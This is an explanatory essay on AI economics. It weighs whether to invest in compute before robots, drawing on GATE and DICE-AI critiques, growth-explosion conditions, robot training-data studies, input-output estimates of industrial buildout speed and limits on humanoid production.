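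Building the robots would also have to start early. Physical tasks that make up 40 percent of the work of GATE's 3.6 billion workers would take about 330 million robots working around the clock, costing around $10 trillion at $30,000 each. The world has 4.7 million industrial robots, so the stock would have to double about six times. Steep adjustment costs would be a reason to begin those doublings before AI could control the robots well, just as GATE's planner buys chips before they produce much. With the quadratic adjustment costs of conventional capital, rushing would cost much less than it does for compute, so the planner could wait longer.

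### Why actual investment is so much lower

Firms invested far less in 2025 than the planner would have. Potlogea and Ho say that it is not entirely clear to them why. They consider several explanations:

- AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research.
- Investors doubt how much work AI will be able to do, or expect regulation or heavy taxes on unusually high profits.
- Some tasks may be expensive to automate, such as physical ones that need robots.
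- People may avoid unfamiliar risks, assume that life will go on as before or follow what others do.
- GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

In the GATE paper's own runs, the first explanation accounts for little and uncertainty accounts for more, but the two together still leave a share of 15 percent. Robots are also unlikely to close the gap, because losing 40 percent of the gains would still leave a reason to spend trillions of dollars.

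Potlogea and Ho conclude that the results are at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they weigh this against the harm that AI development might do. The evidence is weak because the model's assumptions about automation are so uncertain. The default requirement of 10^36.5 operations comes from a 2020 report that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI lists this requirement among the most important parameters, along with the range of compute over which automation occurs and the returns to research.

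### What reviewers made of the model

Some critics think the growth GATE predicts is far too fast. By default, it predicts that the world economy will grow by 23 percent in 2027. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the odds of this at around one in a thousand, and Potlogea and Ho also call the figure extremely unlikely. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings that the online version of the model allows and still got growth of 10 percent in 2030. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin finds it suspicious that the results depend so much on this range, since nobody knows its right value.

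Benzell and Fradkin point out that automating every task would require building all the necessary robots. They also object to using one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, because choosing it requires judging how well tasks as different as trimming a hedge and driving a bus can replace each other. This matters for robots because physical tasks may be stronger complements than the average pair of tasks. On a building site, for example, nobody can fit the roof until the walls are up.

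Benzell also doubts the model's assumption of a single rational planner. Competing labs duplicate one another's training runs, so Benzell would divide the model's training compute by five. People who expect to be rich may also save less than the planner does, leaving less to invest in chips and the physical capital needed to use them.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, has the opposite complaint, that growth in GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt argues that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people, and that it was unclear whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories. If it could, the adjustment costs for compute would fall as AI improved, so the planner would have less reason to buy chips early and could buy many more later.

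Ben Golub, an economist who also reviewed the model, praises it for distinguishing hardware progress, which improves only new chips, from software progress, which improves all of them. Golub mainly disagrees with the idea that an economy accumulates AI labor. He argues that it accumulates algorithms and specialized physical capital, which people can turn into workers when they need them. This description makes it easier to see what a stock of robots would add to the model, since a physical AI worker would need different specialized capital from an AI office worker.

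Golub also criticizes the model for keeping the complementarity between human and AI work fixed. AI that starts as an assistant to experts might later supervise or replace them, and the model's predictions could change a good deal if the elasticity changed over time. Golub suggests adding taxes and subsidies to show how private investment would differ from the planner's. It is unclear whether firms would invest more or less than the planner, because research spillovers and rivalry have opposite effects and firms also ignore the dangers of their research.

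The solver, which searches for the planner's best path by repeatedly adjusting a trial plan, can also stop at the wrong answer for some settings. Epoch AI recommends changing the parameters slightly whenever a result looks strange, to see whether it persists. It describes the output as conditional forecasts that are more useful for general patterns than for exact numbers. The early preference for compute is one such pattern, but the $25 trillion figure depends on the settings.

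### A climate model with a slower path

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, the best rate of AI investment is much lower and follows a different path. Its DICE-AI model treats AI as a sector that supplies the rest of the economy. Ye, Tol and Wang compare two scenarios. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and output per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and output per person grows by 4.1 percent in 2100.

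In the information-technology case without climate damage, the best rate first falls and then rises. It is about 2.1 percent of output in 2050 and 3.7 percent in 2100. With climate damage and weak climate policy, it is just under 2 percent in 2050 and 3.3 percent in 2100, because warming lowers the return on AI capital. In the industrial-revolution case, the best rate in 2100 is 5.1 percent with weak policy and 12.7 percent if governments limit warming to 2°C.

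The difference from GATE's 20 to 24 percent comes mainly from what AI investment can achieve in each model. In GATE, investing can bring full automation forward, so investing a huge amount at the start makes sense. In DICE-AI, AI raises productivity growth and capital's share of income more gradually, and much of the incentive to invest appears only later in the century.

The two models give more similar results for other capital if AI is transformative. In DICE-AI's industrial-revolution case, AI at first draws so much investment away from other capital that its stock shrinks. Like GATE, DICE-AI has no separate stock of robots, so the shrinking stock includes machines that AI might later need for physical work.

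## Whether to buy compute first and robots later

GATE's planner buys chips years before they earn a return because they bring automation closer. A similar argument for buying compute before robots is that compute can run AI researchers who design better robots, control software and factories, so robots bought now would be worse than those bought later. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a version of this argument by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks robotics may take longer to automate than AI research but expects automated engineers to solve the remaining problems. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* describes the same sequence, in which companies first scramble for chips to do the most lucrative intellectual work, AI then quickly learns to control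 robots, and a rush to build billions of robots follows.

### A low return now or a higher one later

Suppose an investor can hold compute for a year and then buy a robot. Buying the robot now makes sense only if it earns more over the year than its user cost, which is the net return forgone on compute plus the value the robot loses to wear and falling prices. If compute earns 20 percent, robots lose 20 percent of their value to wear and robot prices fall by 40 percent, the robot has to earn more than 80 cents per dollar of its purchase price. Better quality counts as a price fall too. A robot that costs the same next year but does two-thirds more work is 40 percent cheaper per unit of work.

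Buying compute first can return much more over several years than buying robots first. Suppose compute earns 25 percent a year, today's robots earn 10 percent, and improved robots that earn 50 percent arrive after three years. An investor starts with $100 and reinvests everything. Holding compute for three years and then switching to robots yields $659 after six years. Buying robots at the start yields $449 if a software update makes the old robots as good as the new ones, and $225 if the old robots lose half their value when the new ones appear.

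This example ignores diminishing returns and the cost of expanding quickly. It also assumes that the improved robots arrive after three years no matter what people buy in the meantime. Much of the disagreement about whether to buy compute or robots first is about that assumption.

### Why cognitive work may come first

In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, partly because the most important cognitive tasks, such as AI research, are less varied than physical ones. Documents and meeting notes record how people do these cognitive tasks, whereas data on physical work is expensive to gather. The cognitive tasks also take place entirely on computers, which avoids many practical difficulties.

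AI is also improving faster than robotics. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and that robots double in efficiency every one to four years. At those rates, after five years a dollar would buy about 180 times as much effective compute, but only 2.4 to 32 times as much robot capacity. Developers can also run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as they have trained it, while millions of robots would take years to build.

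Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial buildout into stages, which they order without giving dates.

| Stage | Estimated gain | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labor | About ten times as much physical output, once | Before robots can replace manual workers; potentially quick, depending on regulation and how people adapt |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots double in number about once a year at first, then faster | As human labor approaches its limits |
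| Nanotechnology (machines built at very small scale) | Doubling in days or weeks | As larger machines approach their physical limits |

One basis for the yearly doubling is that US factories produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of physical capital. If all of that went into more factories, the capital stock would double in roughly two years, and Davidson and Hadshar think good AI management could make this two to four times faster. An appendix to the note gives a more cautious "few years" for the first doublings, and the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

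### What AI can do with human hands

In the first stage, people keep doing the physical work and AI tells them how to do it better. Workers wear cameras or other sensors, and AI uses the recordings to advise each of them, improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. The tenfold gain comes from average workers approaching the best (2×), average firms approaching the best (3×), and office workers moving into manual jobs (2×).

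That estimate understates how much a shortage of machines would limit output. Suppose half of all workers do physical work at the start, the other half join them, and everyone becomes twice as productive. Effective physical labor quadruples, but in Kording and Marinescu's model of the physical sector, output rises by only 62 percent if the stock of machines stays the same. If better management then triples output, it reaches about five times its starting level. With Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, where workers replace machines more easily, it reaches about eight times.

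Even the tripling may be optimistic, since some firms do better because they own better equipment. Doubling the manual workforce would also be impossible in countries where most people already do manual work. But even a twofold or threefold gain would be enormous and would need few robots.

AI-directed labor makes robots less urgent at first. If it increases physical output fivefold and prices stay the same, the crossover formula implies that the economy can use five times as much intelligence before robots become the better purchase. With AI capital doubling every six months, that delays the crossover by about 14 months. Meanwhile, the return on ordinary tools and machines rises.

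Manual workers would not necessarily earn less. The early rise in prices that Binder expects could draw more people into factories. Once most available people are working close to their limits, any additional physical labor has to come from machines. Better-run factories could build those machines more cheaply, and recordings from workers' sensors could help train them.

### Whether human-level AI would know what to build

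The case for waiting also depends on how much more research it will take to build capable robots. Later in the series on the industrial explosion, Binder asks whether human-level AI would know what machines to build, and concludes that it probably would. The analysis covers only the heavy industries that an expanding machine economy needs, so it leaves out waiters, teachers and lawyers.

Binder uses US data on the tasks in each occupation to estimate that more than half of the tasks in these industries are either unnecessary without human workers or possible to do remotely. Operating vehicles and other machines makes up another 6 percent, and inspecting things or reading instruments 8 percent. The remaining 33 percent requires movement and dexterity. Half of this manual work is in factories, where engineers can rearrange the surroundings to suit a robot. Another 32 percent of it is outdoor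 work, and 18 percent is installation, maintenance and repair.

Binder cites amputees as part of the evidence that existing machines could do most of the manual work. They farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, so intelligence can make up for a crude hand. Robots' skills are also improving quickly. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of manipulation challenges that robots could not yet do, and within months the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with simple grippers. Binder guesses that today's designs still could not do a few percent of tasks, mainly threading flexible cables and working by feel inside cramped equipment.

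The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic about robot hands. He argues that current robots will not become dexterous because their makers don't try to reproduce the human hand's sense of touch, which relies on about 17,000 receptors. Binder replies that most production doesn't need such a hand, since a machine can have a tool mounted directly on its arm. That is persuasive for factories but less so for repairs to old buildings. Binder assesses construction as a whole rather than task by task.

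A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Another reply is that AI well short of human level could already help by writing better physics simulators for training robots. Robot control might then improve earlier than Binder assumes, and robots might become a good investment before AI can do every office job.

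The essay *Toward deep automation* favors single-motion devices over general-purpose robots. A production line might need 1,000 different motions. If a device that makes one motion costs a hundredth as much as a general-purpose robot and works ten times as fast, a line of such devices produces 1,000 times as much per dollar as the robot. Designing the devices is the expensive part, and AI could do it. The essay cites a Chinese company that used AI to help with engineering and, according to its head, cut the cost of a chess-playing robot arm from about $40,000 to $1,000.

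If specialized machines are so much better, general-purpose robots bought today are a poor investment and design should come first. But Binder thinks the buildout would take several years anyway and engineers could improve the designs during it, so there is little reason to finish the research before ordering machines. Both views require AI that can design or control the machines, which makes compute valuable early.

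### When research pays for more research

Compute used for research can also speed up later research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with research on software, on hardware and on technology in general. In the model, progress in each field makes AI cheaper or more productive, which speeds up research in all three. It also raises output, some of which pays for more chips and research.

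Their 2025 presentation gives the condition for explosive growth. In each sector, f is the fraction of tasks AI does. For each kind of research, r is the percentage by which the technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 percent. The subscripts S, h, A and Y stand for software research, hardware research, general research and the production of goods. Growth is explosive if

f_S r_S + f_h r_h + f_A r_A/(1 − β) + f_Y α/(1 − β) > 1,

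where α is the weight on labor in production and β is the weight on conventional capital.

The condition follows from a 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI work:

- Software eventually improves by f_S r_S percent, and chips by f_h r_h percent.
- Better general technology raises output by f_A r_A/(1 − β) percent. The division by 1 − β reflects the extra conventional capital that higher output pays for.
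- AI's own work in production raises output by a further f_Y α/(1 − β) percent.
- Higher output pays for proportionally more chips.

The amount of AI work is the product of software quality, chip quality and the number of chips, so these percentages add up. If they add up to more than 1, the initial increase leads to a larger one, and growth keeps accelerating. If they add up to less than 1, each increase is smaller than the last.

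With estimates from earlier research, Davidson and colleagues simplify the condition to

f_S + 5f_h + 0.5f_A + f_Y > 1.

Full automation of software research alone brings the sum only to the threshold. Adding 5 percent automation in the other three sectors brings it to about 1.33, of which hardware research contributes 0.25. In Davidson and colleagues' 2026 simulation, this combination produces a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite in that time. In reality, energy, materials or some other limit would stop growth first.

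The simplified condition gives hardware research a much higher priority than robots. If physical work makes up 40 percent of production, robots that automated all of it would add 0.4 to the sum. Hardware research has a weight of 5, so AI would add the same amount by taking over another 8 percent of it. That weight comes from the history of Moore's law, the long-run doubling of transistors per chip, and it would shrink if chips neared their physical limits. Some hardware research also requires people or robots to run experiments in laboratories and fabs.

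The model has no separate stock of robots, and its basic version assumes that more AI work can make up for missing human work fairly easily, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. The 2026 paper finds that bottlenecks do not change the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, but for physical tasks that would require robots. The model therefore supports an early focus on compute but does not show that buying robots can be delayed indefinitely.

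### What deployment teaches

Early robots may be inferior, but using them could make later ones better. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where doing a task produces data that makes capital more productive at that task and related ones. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply than people, and the extra production then generates more data.

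AI eventually does almost everything if σ ≤ 1/η, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and η measures how strongly data raises the productivity of capital. At Kording and Marinescu's elasticity of 0.6, this holds for any η up to about 1.7. If σ is above 1/η, capital can stay concentrated in tasks with plenty of data while people keep the rest. Even then, the economy automates fully in the long run if every task can benefit from data on every other task, directly or through a chain of other tasks.

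The transition can be very uneven. A core of closely related tasks with plenty of data may automate quickly, while other tasks are delayed until useful data reaches them. Office work seems to fit the first group and physical work the second. Farboodi and colleagues also find that if capital doesn't grow, the share of tasks done by people declines ever more slowly, but that once people can reinvest output in capital, growth eventually becomes explosive.

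In this model, firms generally collect the wrong mix of data because they ignore how their production adds to the data that others will use. When tasks are complementary enough, a social planner initially puts more capital than firms would into tasks that lack data. If physical work is short of data, this is an argument for deploying robots before they are profitable. The argument is not decisive, because the model has only one kind of capital and because human work also produces data, some of which people could record with wearable cameras.

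Production experience also makes robots cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar guess, based on other industries, that the cost of robots will halve after total production doubles one to five times. Early doublings are cheap because so few robots exist. When they wrote, manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total. At $25,000 each, one doubling from that level would cost $2.5 billion and three would cost $17.5 billion, less than half the price of a large AI data center. Five would cost up to $78 billion.

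But some of this learning may not need robots. The estimate of three doublings for the whole economy comes from a study that measured cumulative research spending, not units produced. AI researchers might therefore provide part of the improvement that, on an experience curve, appears to come from production.

### Simulation and real-world robot data

Compute can already replace some real-world practice. *SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn one human demonstration in simulation into 16,000 simulated ones for each of three two-armed tasks, such as hanging a mug on a rack. Robots trained on no real-world data succeeded more than 96 percent of the time with real objects they had never encountered. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task, the average success rate was 57.6 percent. The method also outperformed training on 60 real demonstrations per task by 30 percent.

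Sixty demonstrations are too few for this comparison to show that simulation could replace the experience of thousands of working robots. Still, real data does not always help. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), training on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations produced a 55 percent success rate on one humanoid task, lower than training on simulation alone. The researchers suspect that remaining differences between real and simulated images limited the benefit of combining the two kinds of data.

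In other experiments, real data helped much more than its quantity suggests. *InstructMove* (2026) tested robots 50 times on each of two tasks. Going from 200 to 2,000 simulated demonstrations added six successes in total, and 200 real demonstrations then added another nine. *SimScale*, a 2025 driving study unrelated to the robot paper of the same name, found that simulation built from real scenes helped most with only 10,000 real scenes, but the gains stayed high as the real dataset grew to 100,000.

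Simulation seems weakest where contact between objects matters. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), adding simulated data raised one control method's success rate from 60 to 80 percent on one hard task and from 30 to 50 percent on another. A different method never succeeded at either task, whatever the mix of data. Since the first method learned both tasks, the limits of simulation don't fully explain the second method's failure.

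A third option for robot makers is to record people. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation recorded with hand-held devices, without robots. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), adding 5,000 hours of human video raised average success on three real-robot tasks from 55 to 85 percent, with the robot data unchanged. The gain depended on how the researchers turned the video into training signals, and when they used hand movements, 5,000 hours brought no gain over robot data alone. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that simulation combined with human and robot recordings beat robot recordings alone for the same two to eight hours of data collection.

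Human recordings cannot fully replace robot data either. *UniWAM* (2026) increased robot data from 250 to 5,000 hours, and performance in unfamiliar settings improved throughout. Adding the same amount of human video made performance worse when the datasets were small. But AI-directed workers could produce human video on a far larger scale.

Leading robot models are still trained on only 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, according to figures reported in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey. A thousand robots working 2,000 hours each would record 2 million hours in a year, a hundred times the upper figure. At $25,000 each, they would cost $25 million. The need for data is therefore a good reason to deploy thousands of robots early, but a weak one for deploying millions.

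A thousand robots repeating one job would learn much less than a thousand spread across many workplaces. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that large experiments have often found that new environments and objects help more than repetition. It adds that existing studies mostly measure how training data improves a robot before deployment, and do not show how a working robot's experience helps it with the next job. This makes the main benefit of early deployment hard to estimate.

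### When each order wins

In the earlier example, the improved robots arrived after three years even if nobody bought the old ones. The table shows what happens to the $100 if skipping early deployment delays the improved robots. They still arrive after three years under the robots-first plans.

| Arrival of improved robots without early deployment | Compute first | Robots first, with software upgrades | Robots first, losing half their value |
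|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | $659 | $449 | $225 |
| After 5 years | $458 | $449 | $225 |
| After 6 years | $381 | $449 | $225 |

Buying compute first is clearly better when AI research, simulation and human recordings can provide most of the improvement. It is also better when new robots will need different bodies. Buying robots first is better when progress depends on robots doing real work, waiting would delay that progress by several years, and software can upgrade the old machines. If Binder is right that control is the main obstacle, such upgrades are plausible, but *Toward deep automation* gives reasons to expect the bodies to change too.

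A small early fleet may capture most of both advantages. If everyone puts $10 of each $100 into robots and $90 into compute, and this brings the improved robots after three years, each investor ends up with $638. But an investor who buys no robots while everyone else does gets $659. If nobody buys robots and the improved robots take five years, each investor gets only $458. Firms that can keep their robots' data to themselves have more reason to deploy early, and a subsidy could give other firms a similar reason.

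If factories and supply chains take longer to expand than robots take to improve, that is another reason to start before robots are good. Investors with poor access to advanced chips also give up less by buying robots early. If compute earned them only 10 percent a year, the same as today's robots, buying upgradeable robots first would cost them nothing, even if it didn't make improved robots arrive sooner. This may matter for competition between countries. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

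## How the timing of the shift changes the speed of the industrial buildout

The faster machines can build more machines, the more an economy loses by postponing robots and factories. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the limit for a fully automated economy at about one doubling a year, which is fast enough to make the loss from delay large. But an economy that starts from today's mix of industries would need several years to reach that pace.

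### From purchase records to a growth rate

Every five years the Census Bureau asks US businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis combines the answers into input-output tables. An entry might record how much electricity goes into a dollar of aluminum. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

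Binder starts with the most recent tables, from 2017, and replaces the workers in 398 industries with machines. Replacing $100 of yearly wages takes about $5 of data centers, plus another $10 of robot bodies if the work is physical. These amounts assume that a $425,000 server replaces 130 full-time workers and a $30,000 robot body replaces four. Production methods otherwise stay the same, so a ton of steel still takes as much ore, power and furnace capacity as before.

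A made-up economy with two automated industries shows how the growth rate follows:

- A dollar of machinery uses up 10 cents of machinery and 30 cents of metal, and requires 80 cents of installed machines.
- A dollar of metal uses up 10 cents of machinery and 20 cents of metal, and requires $1 of installed machines.
- Installed machines lose 10 percent of their value a year.

To produce $100 of machinery a year, this economy needs $37.50 of metal. The two industries use up $13.75 of the machinery, and another $11.75 replaces worn-out machines. That leaves $74.50 of new machines to add to an installed stock of $117.50, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.63 a year. Since the new machines immediately start building others, the economy doubles in 1.1 years. It grows this fast only with this mix of machinery and metal, because extra metal would go unused and too little would leave the machine builders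 short.

The full calculation solves the same problem for all the industries at once:

(I − A − D)x = gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry, I is the identity matrix, A records the inputs used up per dollar of output, D records the replacement of worn-out capital, and B records the capital required. The solution in which every industry has positive output gives the maximum growth rate g. People consume nothing in this calculation.

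The table gives g for different assumptions about how intensively factories run and what it costs to replace workers. The rates compound continuously, so at a rate of 0.56, output grows 75 percent in a year.

| How factories operate | Free robots and AI | Central cost estimate | Ten times the central cost | Doubling time at central cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
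| At full capacity during existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1.0 years |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.9 years |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Tables for other advanced economies give comparable results. Binder also adjusts the around-the-clock rate of 0.79 for factors that the table omits. Doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels lowers the rate to 0.70, and adding average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures lowers it to 0.59.

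A switch away from fossil fuels would slow growth more. At projected 2030 costs, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear plants supplying all the power, and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder acknowledges that four hours would not be enough for a reliable solar grid, so the solar figure is optimistic for 2030 technology.

### Where the output goes

The fastest-growing economy produces mostly buildings, machines and materials.

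| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

Robots and data centers together account for less than 2 percent of output, compared with 17 percent for machinery. Some compute spending is counted under electronics, which includes chips, but the total is still small. In the model, data centers have about $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly revenue. They account for 0.5 percent of output, so their capital is worth about 1.5 percent of the economy's yearly output.

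In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, AI workers receive 70 percent of investment because firms use much more labor when it gets cheaper. The input-output model instead fixes the amount of labor needed for each dollar of output, as if the elasticity of substitution between labor and other capital were zero. Once machines fill every job, another server adds nothing until someone builds another factory, so the crossover comes after relatively little spending on compute.

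The wage figures also give a split between robots and compute. If three-quarters of an industry's wages are for physical work, replacing $100 of wages takes $7.50 of robot bodies and $5 of compute. This 60/40 split is close to even because replacing a physical worker takes both a robot body and compute. But it leaves out compute for most consumer services, and for research because technology in the model never improves. It also assumes that 1 PFLOP/s matches a human brain, which is very uncertain.

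### Seeding a self-reproducing sector

The maximum rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. A simpler model asks how long a small automated sector would take to outgrow everything else. Investors put a share f of today's output Y into the sector each year. Its capital K also grows at the rate g because it reinvests everything it makes:

dK/dt = gK + fY.

If the sector starts with nothing and the rest of the economy stays the same size, its capital after t years is

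K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

The economy's output has doubled once the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output takes k dollars of capital, this happens when K = kY, or after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f) years.

US investment in physical capital is about 13 percent of GDP. If all of it went to the automated sector, output would double in about five years; if only 0.1 percent of GDP did, it would take about twelve. A growth rate of 0.6 and a capital-output ratio of 3 roughly reproduce both figures, giving 4.5 and 12.5 years.

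The amount of seed money matters little because the sector soon finances itself. With a growth rate of 0.55 and a capital-output ratio of 3, halving the seed from 5 to 2.5 percent of GDP delays the doubling by 1.2 years. Starting a year late delays the doubling by as much as cutting the seed from 5 to 2.8 percent.

### When a year's delay is worth it

The formula can show how much technology would have to improve to justify waiting, though Binder does not use it to compare physical automation with compute. Suppose investors could either seed the machine sector now or spend a year buying compute that improves the sector's technology. Waiting breaks even when the improvement cuts the doubling time by a year. The table assumes a current growth rate of 0.55 and a capital-output ratio of 3.

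| Share of GDP invested | Years to double without waiting | Growth rate that justifies a one-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.5 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 9.3 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 6.4 | 0.69 |
| 13% | 4.8 | 0.79 |

With 5 percent of GDP invested, the growth rate has to rise by about a quarter. Cheaper robots and compute could not raise it that much at current factory hours, since it would reach only 0.61 even if they were free. Running factories around the clock would be enough, but this doesn't require better robots if today's can already do the work. Large investors need a bigger improvement because their doubling comes sooner, so faster growth has less time to make up for the lost year.

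Waiting makes more sense if the first robots are very expensive. At ten times the central cost, growth is 0.33 and doubling takes 9.2 years. At the central cost, doubling takes 6.3 years, so investors could wait almost three years for costs to fall that far without finishing later. Suppose robot and compute costs both halved in a year, which is the fast end of Forethought's range for robots. A one-year wait would then save time only if those costs started above about six times the central estimate. This threshold is interpolated from the published growth rates.

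In all these comparisons, an investor who starts early keeps the old technology. But if the improvement arrives in a year regardless, and the first machines can use it, there is no reason to wait. Starting now at a growth rate of 0.55 and switching to 0.70 after a year doubles output in 5.4 years, compared with 6.4 for waiting. Even if progress depends on buying compute, the compute may not take the whole budget. If half of the first year's 5 percent is enough, putting the other half into machines doubles output in 5.8 years.

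### Starting from today's industries

The seeding formula treats the machine sector as one industry that can buy whatever it needs, but in practice the sector would compete with other buyers for machine tools, steel and electricity. Binder therefore also simulates the transition across 71 industries, with a planner who decides how much each one produces and where new capital goes. Nobody can build a factory until other industries have made the parts. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels, and all additional output goes into further growth.

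According to the turnpike theorem in economics, the best way to reach almost any production goal over a long enough period is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there for most of the time, and switch to the desired product near the end. The early investments would therefore be nearly the same whether a planner wanted more electricity, more shoes or almost anything else. A planner who wanted as much compute as possible in fifteen years would start by building machine tools, metalworks and power plants.

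Industries expand at very different speeds in the simulation. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. Energy grows slowest because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Everything else also needs energy, so Binder uses utility output to measure the overall size of the economy.

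| Energy output | Free robots and AI, current factory hours | Central costs, current factory hours | Central costs, around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The second and third doublings are faster because by then the economy has built up its weakest industries. Longer factory hours help far more than free robots, which bring the first doubling forward by only about two months. Longer hours also let existing factories produce more before anyone builds new ones.

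Building up the right industries before full automation could save at most two to four years. In the 71-industry model, the maximum growth rate at central costs and current factory hours is 0.53 per year, so an economy that already had the ideal mix of industries would reach eight times its starting size in 3.9 years instead of 7.7. With factories running around the clock, the maximum is 0.71, and the same growth would take 2.9 years instead of 4.9. No country is likely to achieve the ideal mix beforehand, but partial preparation would save some of that time.

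Energy is the best candidate for such early spending because it takes longest to expand and is useful whether people or robots run the factories. Investment in data centers can help, since power plants and transmission lines built for servers could later supply factories. The servers themselves would do less to speed up this stage.

Reusing existing buildings and machines would speed up the buildout only a little. The US economy has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most are in industries such as housing, retail and health care, and are either still in use or poorly suited to making machines. Letting the planner dismantle these assets for parts brings the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most, even if nearly all the parts are reusable.

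### Construction time and saving

The times above assume that new capital starts working as soon as someone pays for it. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between paying for capital and using it is about half the construction time, because builders install much of the equipment near the end. Robot crews working day and night might cut this average delay to between 0.3 and 0.5 years. With that delay, the first doubling of energy would take about four years under around-the-clock operation, instead of 2.4.

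The next table combines construction delays with limits on how much of GDP people reinvest. The planner invests less than the limit if investing that much would push consumption below today's level. All cases assume around-the-clock operation.

| Maximum share of GDP reinvested | Energy doubles with no delay | With a half-year delay | With a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
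| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

A half-year delay sets the buildout back more than cutting reinvestment from 70 to 30 percent does. Investors who want a fast buildout would therefore gain a lot from faster construction. AI could help speed up construction before robots can do the building, for example by planning the work and coordinating deliveries.

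Reinvesting more than about 70 percent doesn't speed up growth, because at that point the limit is how fast the machine-building industries can expand. Restaurants and hairdressers can't make machine tools, so giving up their services would free few of the resources needed to build factories. Even at lower reinvestment rates, the right equipment can be scarcer than money. Spending savings on robots without expanding the industries that supply them would mostly raise prices.

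Living standards could rise during the buildout without stopping it. With half of GDP reinvested and a half-year delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Binder does not predict how much people would reinvest, because rivalry could raise the rate while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could lower it. One reader of the series doubted that people would want enough new goods to sustain such growth. Another replied that arms races or projects to remake the world could absorb any amount of output.

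### Whether robot makers could keep up

If robots cost $30,000 each, the simulation has more than 20 million after about four years, and hundreds of millions after eight if factories run around the clock. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and ask how many they could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027.

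Their estimates for yearly humanoid production by the end of 2030 are:

- 1.5 to 3 million, which they consider clearly achievable
- 5 to 10 million, which is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively
- more than 15 million, which would require things to go unusually well

Precision reducers are the tightest constraint. These gear units turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, powerful movement, and a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Today's entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making 10 million a year would also require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and a new plant takes six to nine months to build in China but usually two years or more elsewhere. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States.

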